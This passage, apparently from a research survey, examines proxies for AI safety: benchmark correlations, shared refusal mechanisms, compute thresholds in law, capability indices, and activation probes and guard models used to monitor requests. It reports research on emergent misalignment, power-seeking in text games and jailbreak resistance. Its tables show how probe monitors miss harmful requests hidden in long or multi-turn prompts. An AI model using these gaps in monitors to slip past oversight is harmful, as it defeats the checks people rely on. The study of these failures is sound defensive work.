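Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a much broader comparison, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models in the same order. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because their scores barely separated the top models from the middle-ranked ones and four because of problems with answer formats.

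Capability benchmarks consistently ranked models similarly. Reasoning tests predicted the rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they predicted those on other reasoning tests. Even safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues also compared replies to individual prompts. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted hidden results using one ability per model, then using a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label, and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. The gain was largest, at 0.062, between refusal and over-refusal. These two may still be related, because the formula cannot represent a single trait that raises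 one score and lowers the other, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' refusal factor does.

Scores on different safety tests may agree poorly because the harms are separate, but there are other possible causes. One is that a benchmark may measure something other than the harm it is named for. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the passage mentions only that they go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

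Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by format (multiple choice, exact match or marking by a language model) and found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they only separated benchmarks marked by a language model from all the others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. This strengthens the suspicion that some of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' factors result from the marking method.

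Labels such as "bias" also cover many behaviours, and a model that avoids one stereotype may not avoid another. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sorted the prompts of five safety datasets by meaning and found six clusters, with privacy prominent in one dataset and self-harm in another. But differences between prompts cannot show whether models that fail on one kind also tend to fail on another.

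### Shared machinery inside a model

The strongest evidence for a common factor comes from experiments on individual models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to one type of harmful output. They set these weights to zero, except for any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Then they tested whether the model could still produce other types of harmful output when its refusals were bypassed.

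Its ability to do so dropped sharply. Removing weights linked to malware also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the category used to find the weights and the category tested, so a few ambiguous prompts do not explain the result. The weights for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially, but the weights for harmful output hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions. In the main experiments, removing about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000 had a large effect, while removing random weights of similar size did not.

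This is causal evidence, which correlations between benchmarks cannot provide. It shows that several kinds of harmful output require some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that it does not show those weights are sufficient, and a model with only those weights does not work at all.

The shared machinery may also come more from safety training than from anything the harms have in common. Harmful output was much more clearly separated from ordinary ability in models that had gone through such training than in those that had not. Altering the models also made them refuse harmless questions about money more often. So the weights could partly reflect which topics developers taught the model to refuse. If so, the common factor would not extend to hazards outside the refusal training, such as an accidental error about a drug dose.

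Emergent misalignment is a failure in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights for harmful replies did not reduce it. Removing weights specific to emergent misalignment did reduce it, and these weights were also partly shared across topics.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a request. Each probe detects one type of harm, such as racial hate or employment scams, and corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In almost every layer of the model, a single direction captured at least 95% of the probes' combined variation.

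Part of this strong common factor may come from how the probes were trained. Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts, and all 55 probes compared these with ordinary instructions from one other dataset. Sharing a comparison set makes the directions look alike even when the harms have nothing in common. Suppose that each direction ran from the average safe prompt to the average prompt for one harm, and that all these averages were unrelated and equally far from zero. One direction would still capture 51% of the variation. This is well below 95%, but the harmful prompts also shared a source and a style, which a probe could learn instead of harm.

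Other results in the paper suggest that this happened to some extent. The probes' mean accuracy fell from 90% on held-out data of the same kind to 65% on harmful and safe prompts from other sources. The ten words that most strongly triggered the probe for weapons included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", and nine of the ten were also among the top ten for data theft. Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which were still accurate, so one direction does not contain everything the model represents about harm.

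Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a different pattern in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the model's activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the model replies. At the first point, requests grouped mainly by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer them, and at the second mainly by whether the model would refuse them. The activation directions for harmfulness varied more across risk categories than the directions for refusal did.

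This need not contradict Shah and colleagues, since directions can differ and still overlap substantially. It does suggest that much of what harm categories share lies in the decision to refuse, and less in the recognition of harm. Orgad and colleagues' altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so producing harmful text also depends on separate mechanisms.

### How models can share a mechanism and still differ by harm

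The benchmark studies and the internal studies measure different kinds of variation. A factor analysis of benchmarks tests whether models that are worse on one harm are also worse on another. Removing weights from a single model tests whether both harms depend on the same parts of it. A mechanism that works the same way in every model explains none of the differences between models, however important it is.

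Suppose that four models all compute the same internal harm signal and refuse when it passes a threshold. Their developers choose the thresholds separately for weapons and for hate speech, which gives these invented refusal rates:

| Model | Weapons requests refused | Hate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 90% |
| D | 70% | 60% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so a weapons test gives no information about which model is best on hate speech. Yet disabling the shared signal would stop all four models from refusing either kind of request. Scores on different harms are more correlated in real models, since developers who work hard on one harm usually work on others too. This probably accounts for some of the high correlations in HarmBench. A high correlation between two harms therefore doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because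 a careful developer could train two separate safeguards.

The two kinds of evidence therefore support different uses of a proxy. Correlations between models help someone choose which model to buy or release. They support using one good test of harmful requests to rank models on similar requests, at least for the non-copyright topics in HarmBench, but not on truthfulness, bias or over-refusal. They also describe only the models in the sample, so if a developer retrains a model to refuse just one topic, that model can immediately stop fitting the pattern.

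Evidence about internal mechanisms matters more to someone monitoring a single model's requests. It gives reason to expect that a probe trained on some harms will respond to others, including those for which the developer has few examples. Recall for a given class of harm could still be poor, because the component that class shares with other harms may be too weak to raise its scores above those of harmless requests. Neither kind of evidence gives much reason to expect a harm score to catch false medical claims, which are often given in answer to innocent questions.

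## Training compute and general capability scores as proxies for dangerous capabilities

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help with a request, but regulators also want to know what it is able to do, since users can bypass refusals and anyone with a copy of the model can train them away. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, and autonomy (acting without human oversight).

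Testing for each of these dangerous capabilities takes specialists and time, so many laws and company policies start with a quantity that is easier to measure and should rise with all of them. One such quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another is a general capability score, which summarises the model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

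### From compute to harm

The argument for using compute as a proxy is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable in general, more capable models tend to be better at dangerous tasks, and models that are better at dangerous tasks can do more harm.

The link from training compute to general capability has the most evidence behind it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute rises, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. The argument for a link from general capability to dangerous capabilities is that both depend on the same skills. Planning an experiment, finding a flaw in software and running a long project all require a model to follow technical text and correct its own mistakes. Capability benchmarks also support using a general score, because they mostly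 rank models in the same order, unlike safety benchmarks.

Each step from compute to harm loses some information. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between compute and general capability, 0.8 between general and dangerous capability, and 0.5 between dangerous capability and actual harm. If the relationships are linear and each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, the correlations multiply. Compute then correlates at 0.72 with dangerous capability and at 0.36 with harm. Under the previous section's conversion to probabilities, in a pair of models, the one trained with more compute has the greater dangerous capability 76% of the time but does more harm only 62% of the time.

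The argument does not apply to hazards that need little general ability. Raman and colleagues also list discrimination and toxic content, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent, among severe risks. A small image generator can produce such images, so any compute threshold would miss them.

### How developers count training compute

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the hardware:

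compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 operations.

The second method uses the design of the model. For a standard large language model,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

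where parameters are the numbers that the model learns and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure computes a correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens would use about 10^25 operations, the main threshold in EU law. By the hardware method, that is 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed for about 23 days.

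Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more operations to train (1.3 × 10^23) than one with 3.8 billion parameters (7.5 × 10^22), because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

Deciding which operations count is harder. For the 10^25 threshold, developers must include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data (training text written by a model), even for samples they throw away. They may leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data, and the training of a parent model used in distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs.

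That last exclusion can greatly lower a model's total. Suppose a developer has a model with 300 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The developer uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, and then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on that text, which takes another 6 × 10^23. The new model's total is 3.6 × 10^24, well under the threshold, although it learned from a model whose training took five times the threshold.

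The estimate may also be wrong by up to 30%, so a reported 8 × 10^24 could be 1.04 × 10^25. An error of this size matters little for a proxy meant to separate models whose training compute differs by factors of ten.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

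California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the same threshold for reporting to the federal government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23, with exceptions | In use |
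| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked |

The EU figure did not change in the law's first major revision. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments delayed many duties for high-risk systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives 10^25.

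The lower threshold in the revoked US order was a second proxy, covering biological models that the general threshold would have missed. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences can help design biological molecules without being able to write an essay, and it takes far less compute to train than a chatbot. EvolutionaryScale, for example, reported using about 10^24 operations to train the largest version of ESM3, its 2024 protein model. That is ten times the order's biological threshold but a hundredth of its general threshold of 10^26, and it is also below the general threshold of 10^25.

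The EU instead allows exceptions in both directions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This second procedure is probably less dependable than the first. Providers have an incentive to report false alarms because they want to avoid the extra duties, but a miss is corrected only if someone at the Commission or on its scientific panel notices it.

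### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using training compute as a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can have safeguards in place before the model exists. Outsiders can check it, since a cloud company knows roughly how much computing a customer bought without seeing the customer's code. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so rules based on compute fall mainly on developers who can afford to comply.

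Erben and colleagues argue that every other available metric does worse on these criteria. Benchmark results, for instance, exist only once there is a model to test, and they depend on how hard the tester tries. A model can look weak if nobody gives it suitable tools or instructions. Training compute is harder to underestimate this way, since a lack of effort is unlikely to make 10^26 operations look like 10^24.

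The case for using a proxy is strongest when it serves as a filter that only triggers further testing. A false alarm then leads to some unnecessary evaluations, whereas a miss could leave a dangerous model unevaluated. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable if the filter's recall is high. A law that banned every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would need much better evidence that models above that threshold are dangerous.

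Even critics of compute thresholds mostly accept training compute as a pre-screen. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that regulation should pay far more attention to how people run models after training, but still calls training compute a useful pre-screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. The dispute is about how many dangerous models fall below the threshold and whether anything else would catch them.

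### Efficiency, inference and narrow models

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and uses data only up to 2023. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. Models that fall below a fixed compute threshold can therefore be more capable each year.

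A newer model can also be better than an older one that used more compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch had to infer this because OpenAI had not published either figure. It explained the drop by saying that OpenAI had found large gains from reinforcement learning after the main phase of training, and had applied it to a smaller model. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

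Ansari claims that such changes make it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. This is right in the sense that compute alone does not rank the best models correctly, but compute can still be useful as a filter. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability, and that differences in method cause models with equal compute to vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with twice the compute of another would be more capable only about 67% of the time, but one with a thousand times the compute would almost certainly be more capable. A reversal like that of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would matter to a regulator only if the two models fell on different sides of the threshold.

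Inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it, is a more awkward problem for the thresholds. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 if the user uses enough computation at inference. His figures are illustrative, and the real trade-off surely varies by task. Making many attempts helps a hacker who can check automatically whether each one worked, but it helps much less with a laboratory procedure, where each check may take days.

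None of the laws in the table counts inference compute towards its threshold unless a developer uses it to produce training data. Erben and colleagues also say that reasoning at inference and frequent model updates have weakened the link between the first phase of training and capability. The same model can therefore be harmless in a chatbot that uses little inference compute and dangerous in an agent system that uses a lot, even though the compute counted towards the threshold is the same.

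Compute thresholds miss narrow models for a different reason. Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) could improve a particular dangerous skill using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it treats a fine-tune that plans cyber-attacks the same as one that writes product descriptions, because both use far less than a third.

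### How many models will pass each threshold

While more capable models fall below a fixed threshold, a growing number of models also pass it. When the EU agreed on its law in December 2023, that year's largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 operations. By April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

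Kumar and Manning forecast the numbers up to 2028. They first projected total AI compute, assuming it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40% of it to training public models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided this share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
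| Above 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 new models a year |

These forecasts include models that the law will not cover. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and the EU rules might not apply to some image and video generators. The growth rate is a weighted average of two published estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the weights are subjective. Their data came from a list of notable models, which omits many that are well behind the frontier. By 2028 a model just above 10^25 will be well behind the frontier too, so the first row is more likely to be too low than too high.

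The forecast shows a contradiction in the EU rule. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but its proxy for them is a fixed amount of training compute. If frontier training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a model that equals the largest run today will have a tenth of the compute of the largest in about 18 months. A list of 165 models must therefore include some that do not match the most advanced.

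Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for "systemic" models, to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

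Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what it is meant to detect. A threshold for finding models that could help someone make a weapon should fall, because efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to provide the same help each year. If the aim is to find the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. Under the Act, the Commission is to consider both algorithmic improvements, which favor lowering the threshold, and better hardware, which favors raising it.

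Erben and colleagues recommend the second purpose and suggest using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold would do almost exactly that. But it has a serious weakness, because models keep their dangerous capabilities when better ones arrive. A model that could help with a biological weapon in 2026 could help just as much in 2028, when it may be far behind the frontier. A relative threshold is reasonable if regulators mainly want early warning of new capabilities, but they would need other tests for older models and cheap copies of them.

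### General capability scores

A general capability score measures capability directly, so it skips the first step of the argument. The best-known combined score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched in 2025. It uses the item-response formula from the previous section, but with whole benchmarks instead of single prompts. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from a large table of results. This makes it possible to compare the scores of two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmarks, provided that other models' results link the two sets. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

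Unlike training compute, the index accounts for efficiency gains, since a model that reaches the same performance with less compute gets the same score. But nobody can know the score before training, and summarizing capability in a single number assumes that models differ along one dimension. A model that is exceptional at hacking and ordinary at everything else would get a fairly ordinary score.

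Some safety policies therefore use general scores only to decide when to start testing for particular hazards. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, suggests that such a developer may assume its model poses no catastrophic risk if three conditions all hold:

- The model scores below set levels on general tests such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
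- It scores well below experts and leading models on cheap tests related to each hazard.
- Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must test the model much more thoroughly. For biological weapons, the template suggests giving people without technical training harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and comparing their performance with and without the model. The developer repeats the tests every six months and whenever a new model has at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested. Effective compute adjusts the raw count for improvements in training methods, which partly addresses the efficiency objection.

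Together, the three conditions flag models that any one of them would miss. A language model that is unusually good at biology for its general level might be flagged by a biological test but not by the general one. A protein model would score near zero on exam questions and programming, and only the condition on training data would flag it. That condition serves the same purpose as the lower US threshold for biological sequences, but nobody has to choose a number of operations.

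METR leaves the cut-offs blank and calls the simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". The reference scores in the template come from 2024 models, and almost any serious language model released in 2026 would exceed them on the general tests. With cut-offs at that level, nearly every new model would need full testing, which is safe but would save almost no work.

### Safety measures that follow general capability

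A general score could also be a proxy for safety, if more capable models were reliably safer or reliably more dangerous. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a set of models on ordinary capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. They used this component, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, as a general capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general capability.

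Scores on tests of moral knowledge and on TruthfulQA rose strongly with general capability. So did knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, so more capable models were more dangerous on this measure. General capability was much more weakly related to resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), most measures of social bias and the tendency to seek power in text-based games.

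Ren and colleagues mainly warned about misleading claims of progress. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can present ordinary improvement as safety research, which they called safetywashing. Their results also matter for choosing a proxy, because they suggest that a general capability score provides real information about a model's hazardous knowledge but very little about whether its safeguards will hold.

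The models in that study are now old, and later work supports its broad division better than its details. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also separated truthfulness from refusal, but Desai and colleagues found that scores on BBQ, a bias test, correlate with reasoning, so some bias tests do depend on capability. General capability scores predict hazardous knowledge better than hazardous action, because a multiple-choice virology test resembles the exams that make up those scores.

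### Cyber capability in 2026

Results from 2026 directly test whether the general index tracks one dangerous capability. The index itself rose at close to its recent trend. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models had performed above its earlier trends on cyber tasks. It cautioned that it was too early to call this a new trend.

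The general index and the cyber tests use different units, so their growth rates cannot be compared directly. But each can be compared with a forecast from its own past results, and cyber performance moved ahead of its forecast while the general index stayed close to its own. The simplest explanation is that developers worked hard on programming and long computer tasks, which help more with hacking than with most subjects in a general index. Larger inference budgets could also have contributed, because hacking tasks are easy to check, which makes repeated attempts more useful. Or the newest models may just have been unusually good, in which case later ones will fall back towards the old trend.

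A divergence of this kind would hardly affect rankings, since the models with the highest general scores would probably still be among the best hackers, but it would make thresholds less reliable. Suppose that in 2025 a developer finds that models scoring below 155 cannot break into a well-defended network, and decides to run full cyber tests only on models above that score. If cyber skill then grows faster than general capability, a model scoring 152 in 2026 may have the cyber skill the developer expected at 158. The developer would skip the tests on a model that needed them, even though the two scores might be as highly correlated as before. To avoid this, the developer would have to repeat the cyber tests on some models below the cut-off, and move the cut-off when the relationship changes.

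### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The last step, from dangerous capability to harm, is the hardest to test. A model might answer biology questions as well as an expert and still be of little use to a beginner doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work either with language models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the investigators did not know which group a participant was in.

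Language models did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the core workflow. The rate was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with the internet alone, which implies four of 77 people and five of 76. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in cell culture (growing living cells in a dish), where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

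Written tests had suggested a greater danger than the trial did. According to the reference scores in METR's template, OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, answered 73% of questions about laboratory protocols correctly, compared with 79% for human experts. If those scores translated directly into practical help, novices using the stronger models of mid-2025 should have done far better than novices with a search engine, but the trial is good evidence that they did not.

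The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Few people in either group completed the workflow, so a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if the models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The pooled estimate is also compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. The participants were novices, whereas METR's template also covers models that help experts, who may get much more from the same advice because they can already do the physical work.

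The trial also measured the link between test scores and practical help for one generation of models, all now more than a year old. Newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph or a vague description, and people may have become better at asking them for help. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a high biology score in 2025 overstated the danger from novices. Drawing the same conclusion about a model released in 2026 would assume that the link hasn't changed, and nobody has yet published a comparable trial that could confirm this.

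## Harm scores for individual requests

The developer of a deployed model has to decide how to handle each request as it arrives. The usual proxy is a harm score, computed either by an activation probe from the model's internal state or by a guard model from the text.

### How an activation probe works

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of activations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token. A probe turns these numbers into an alarm in four steps:

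1. It reads the activations **x**ⱼ of each token *j* at one layer, often near the middle of the model.
2. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score, *sⱼ* = **w** · **x**ⱼ.
3. It combines the token scores into one score, *S*, for the whole request.
4. It converts *S* to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−(*S* + *b*))), where *b* is a constant, and raises an alarm if the result is above the threshold.

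Developers find the weights and the constant by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless requests. This training doesn't change the language model. Some probes also pass the activations through a small neural network before step 2.

The method chosen in step 3 has a large effect. The table compares five methods on an invented harmful request of six tokens, whose scores are −1, 0, 3, 4, 1 and −1. In the last column, 94 harmless tokens follow the request, each with a score of −1. With *b* at 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm whenever *S* is above 0.

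| Method | How it computes *S* | Request alone | With 94 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all *sⱼ* | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Attention | Σ *aⱼsⱼ* / Σ *aⱼ*, where *aⱼ* = e^(**q** · **x**ⱼ) | 2.25 | −0.63 |
| Moving average | Largest *Eⱼ*, where *Eⱼ* = 0.5*sⱼ* + 0.5*Eⱼ*₋₁ and *E*₀ = 0 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| Rolling mean | Largest average over any two neighbouring tokens | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Maximum | Largest *sⱼ* | 4.00 | 4.00 |

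An attention probe learns a second set of weights, **q**, which determines how much each token counts. In this example, the two highest-scoring tokens have a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1. That isn't enough to outweigh 94 harmless tokens, so the attention probe misses the longer request, as the mean does.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent. The monitor will flag about 0.1% of harmless requests with a thousand tokens and 63% of those with a million.

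A probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations to produce its reply. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B needs about 16,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the computation used for training. A probe also requires access to the activations, which a customer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

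### How guard models differ

Guard models output their verdicts as text, and Abdelnasser and colleagues describe the output of three of them. Llama Guard 4 labels text or images as safe or unsafe and names a hazard category from the MLCommons list. Qwen3Guard can also use the label "controversial", and for replies it reports whether the monitored model refused. A second version of Qwen3Guard reclassifies a reply after every token, so an operator could stop a harmful reply partway through.

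Ordinary language models can do the same job with suitable instructions. McKenzie and colleagues asked several of them whether a conversation was high-stakes. Because some of the models refused to comment on unpleasant material, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "high-stakes" and "low-stakes" verdicts instead of waiting for a written answer. This also produces a score, which lets an operator choose the threshold.

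Guard models work with any language model, including one whose activations are secret. Their category labels also help a reviewer see which hazard is involved, whereas a simple probe produces only a number. But a guard model that has labels for twelve categories may not detect all twelve, as Llama Guard 4's failure on hateful Arabic replies showed.

### One score for many kinds of high-stakes situation

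McKenzie and colleagues tried to cover many hazards with a single probe. They trained it to recognise high-stakes situations, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These can include requests for medical or investment advice and attacks on computer networks.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in four languages, with varied topics, lengths and tones. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated from 4 to 7. They also removed examples that a simple classifier could sort by telltale words such as "trivial".

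The probe was tested on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had a mean AUROC of 0.916. It far outperformed a classifier based on word frequencies, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. A high AUROC often comes with modest recall at such a strict threshold. If the scores of low-stakes and high-stakes cases followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.916 would imply a recall of about 35%.

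The probe also performed better on some kinds of high-stakes situation than others. On the mental health posts, it did worse than almost every language model in the comparison, including some with only a billion parameters, and the researchers could not explain why. On the attempts to provoke harmful replies, it did better than every model except Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o labelled both the training examples and the test cases, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found substantial agreement, but less on the datasets where the concept was hardest to apply.

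A request can also be high-stakes without being harmful. A nurse who checks a drug dose is in a high-stakes situation and has done nothing wrong. The score is therefore better suited to choosing conversations for closer review than to blocking them. A developer can accept many more false alarms when selecting for review than when blocking, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a rate of 20–40% could be reasonable for a first filter.

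### Gemini's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes with a much narrower target, detecting only requests for help with cyber-attacks. Even these requests are hard to identify, because attackers and security engineers often ask about the same software flaws, and both can sound like ordinary programmers.

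The researchers trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on several other kinds of input, including long prompts. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere in the code. The table shows how often some of the monitors failed.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
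|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Probe: attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Probe: moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Probe: attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Probe: attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

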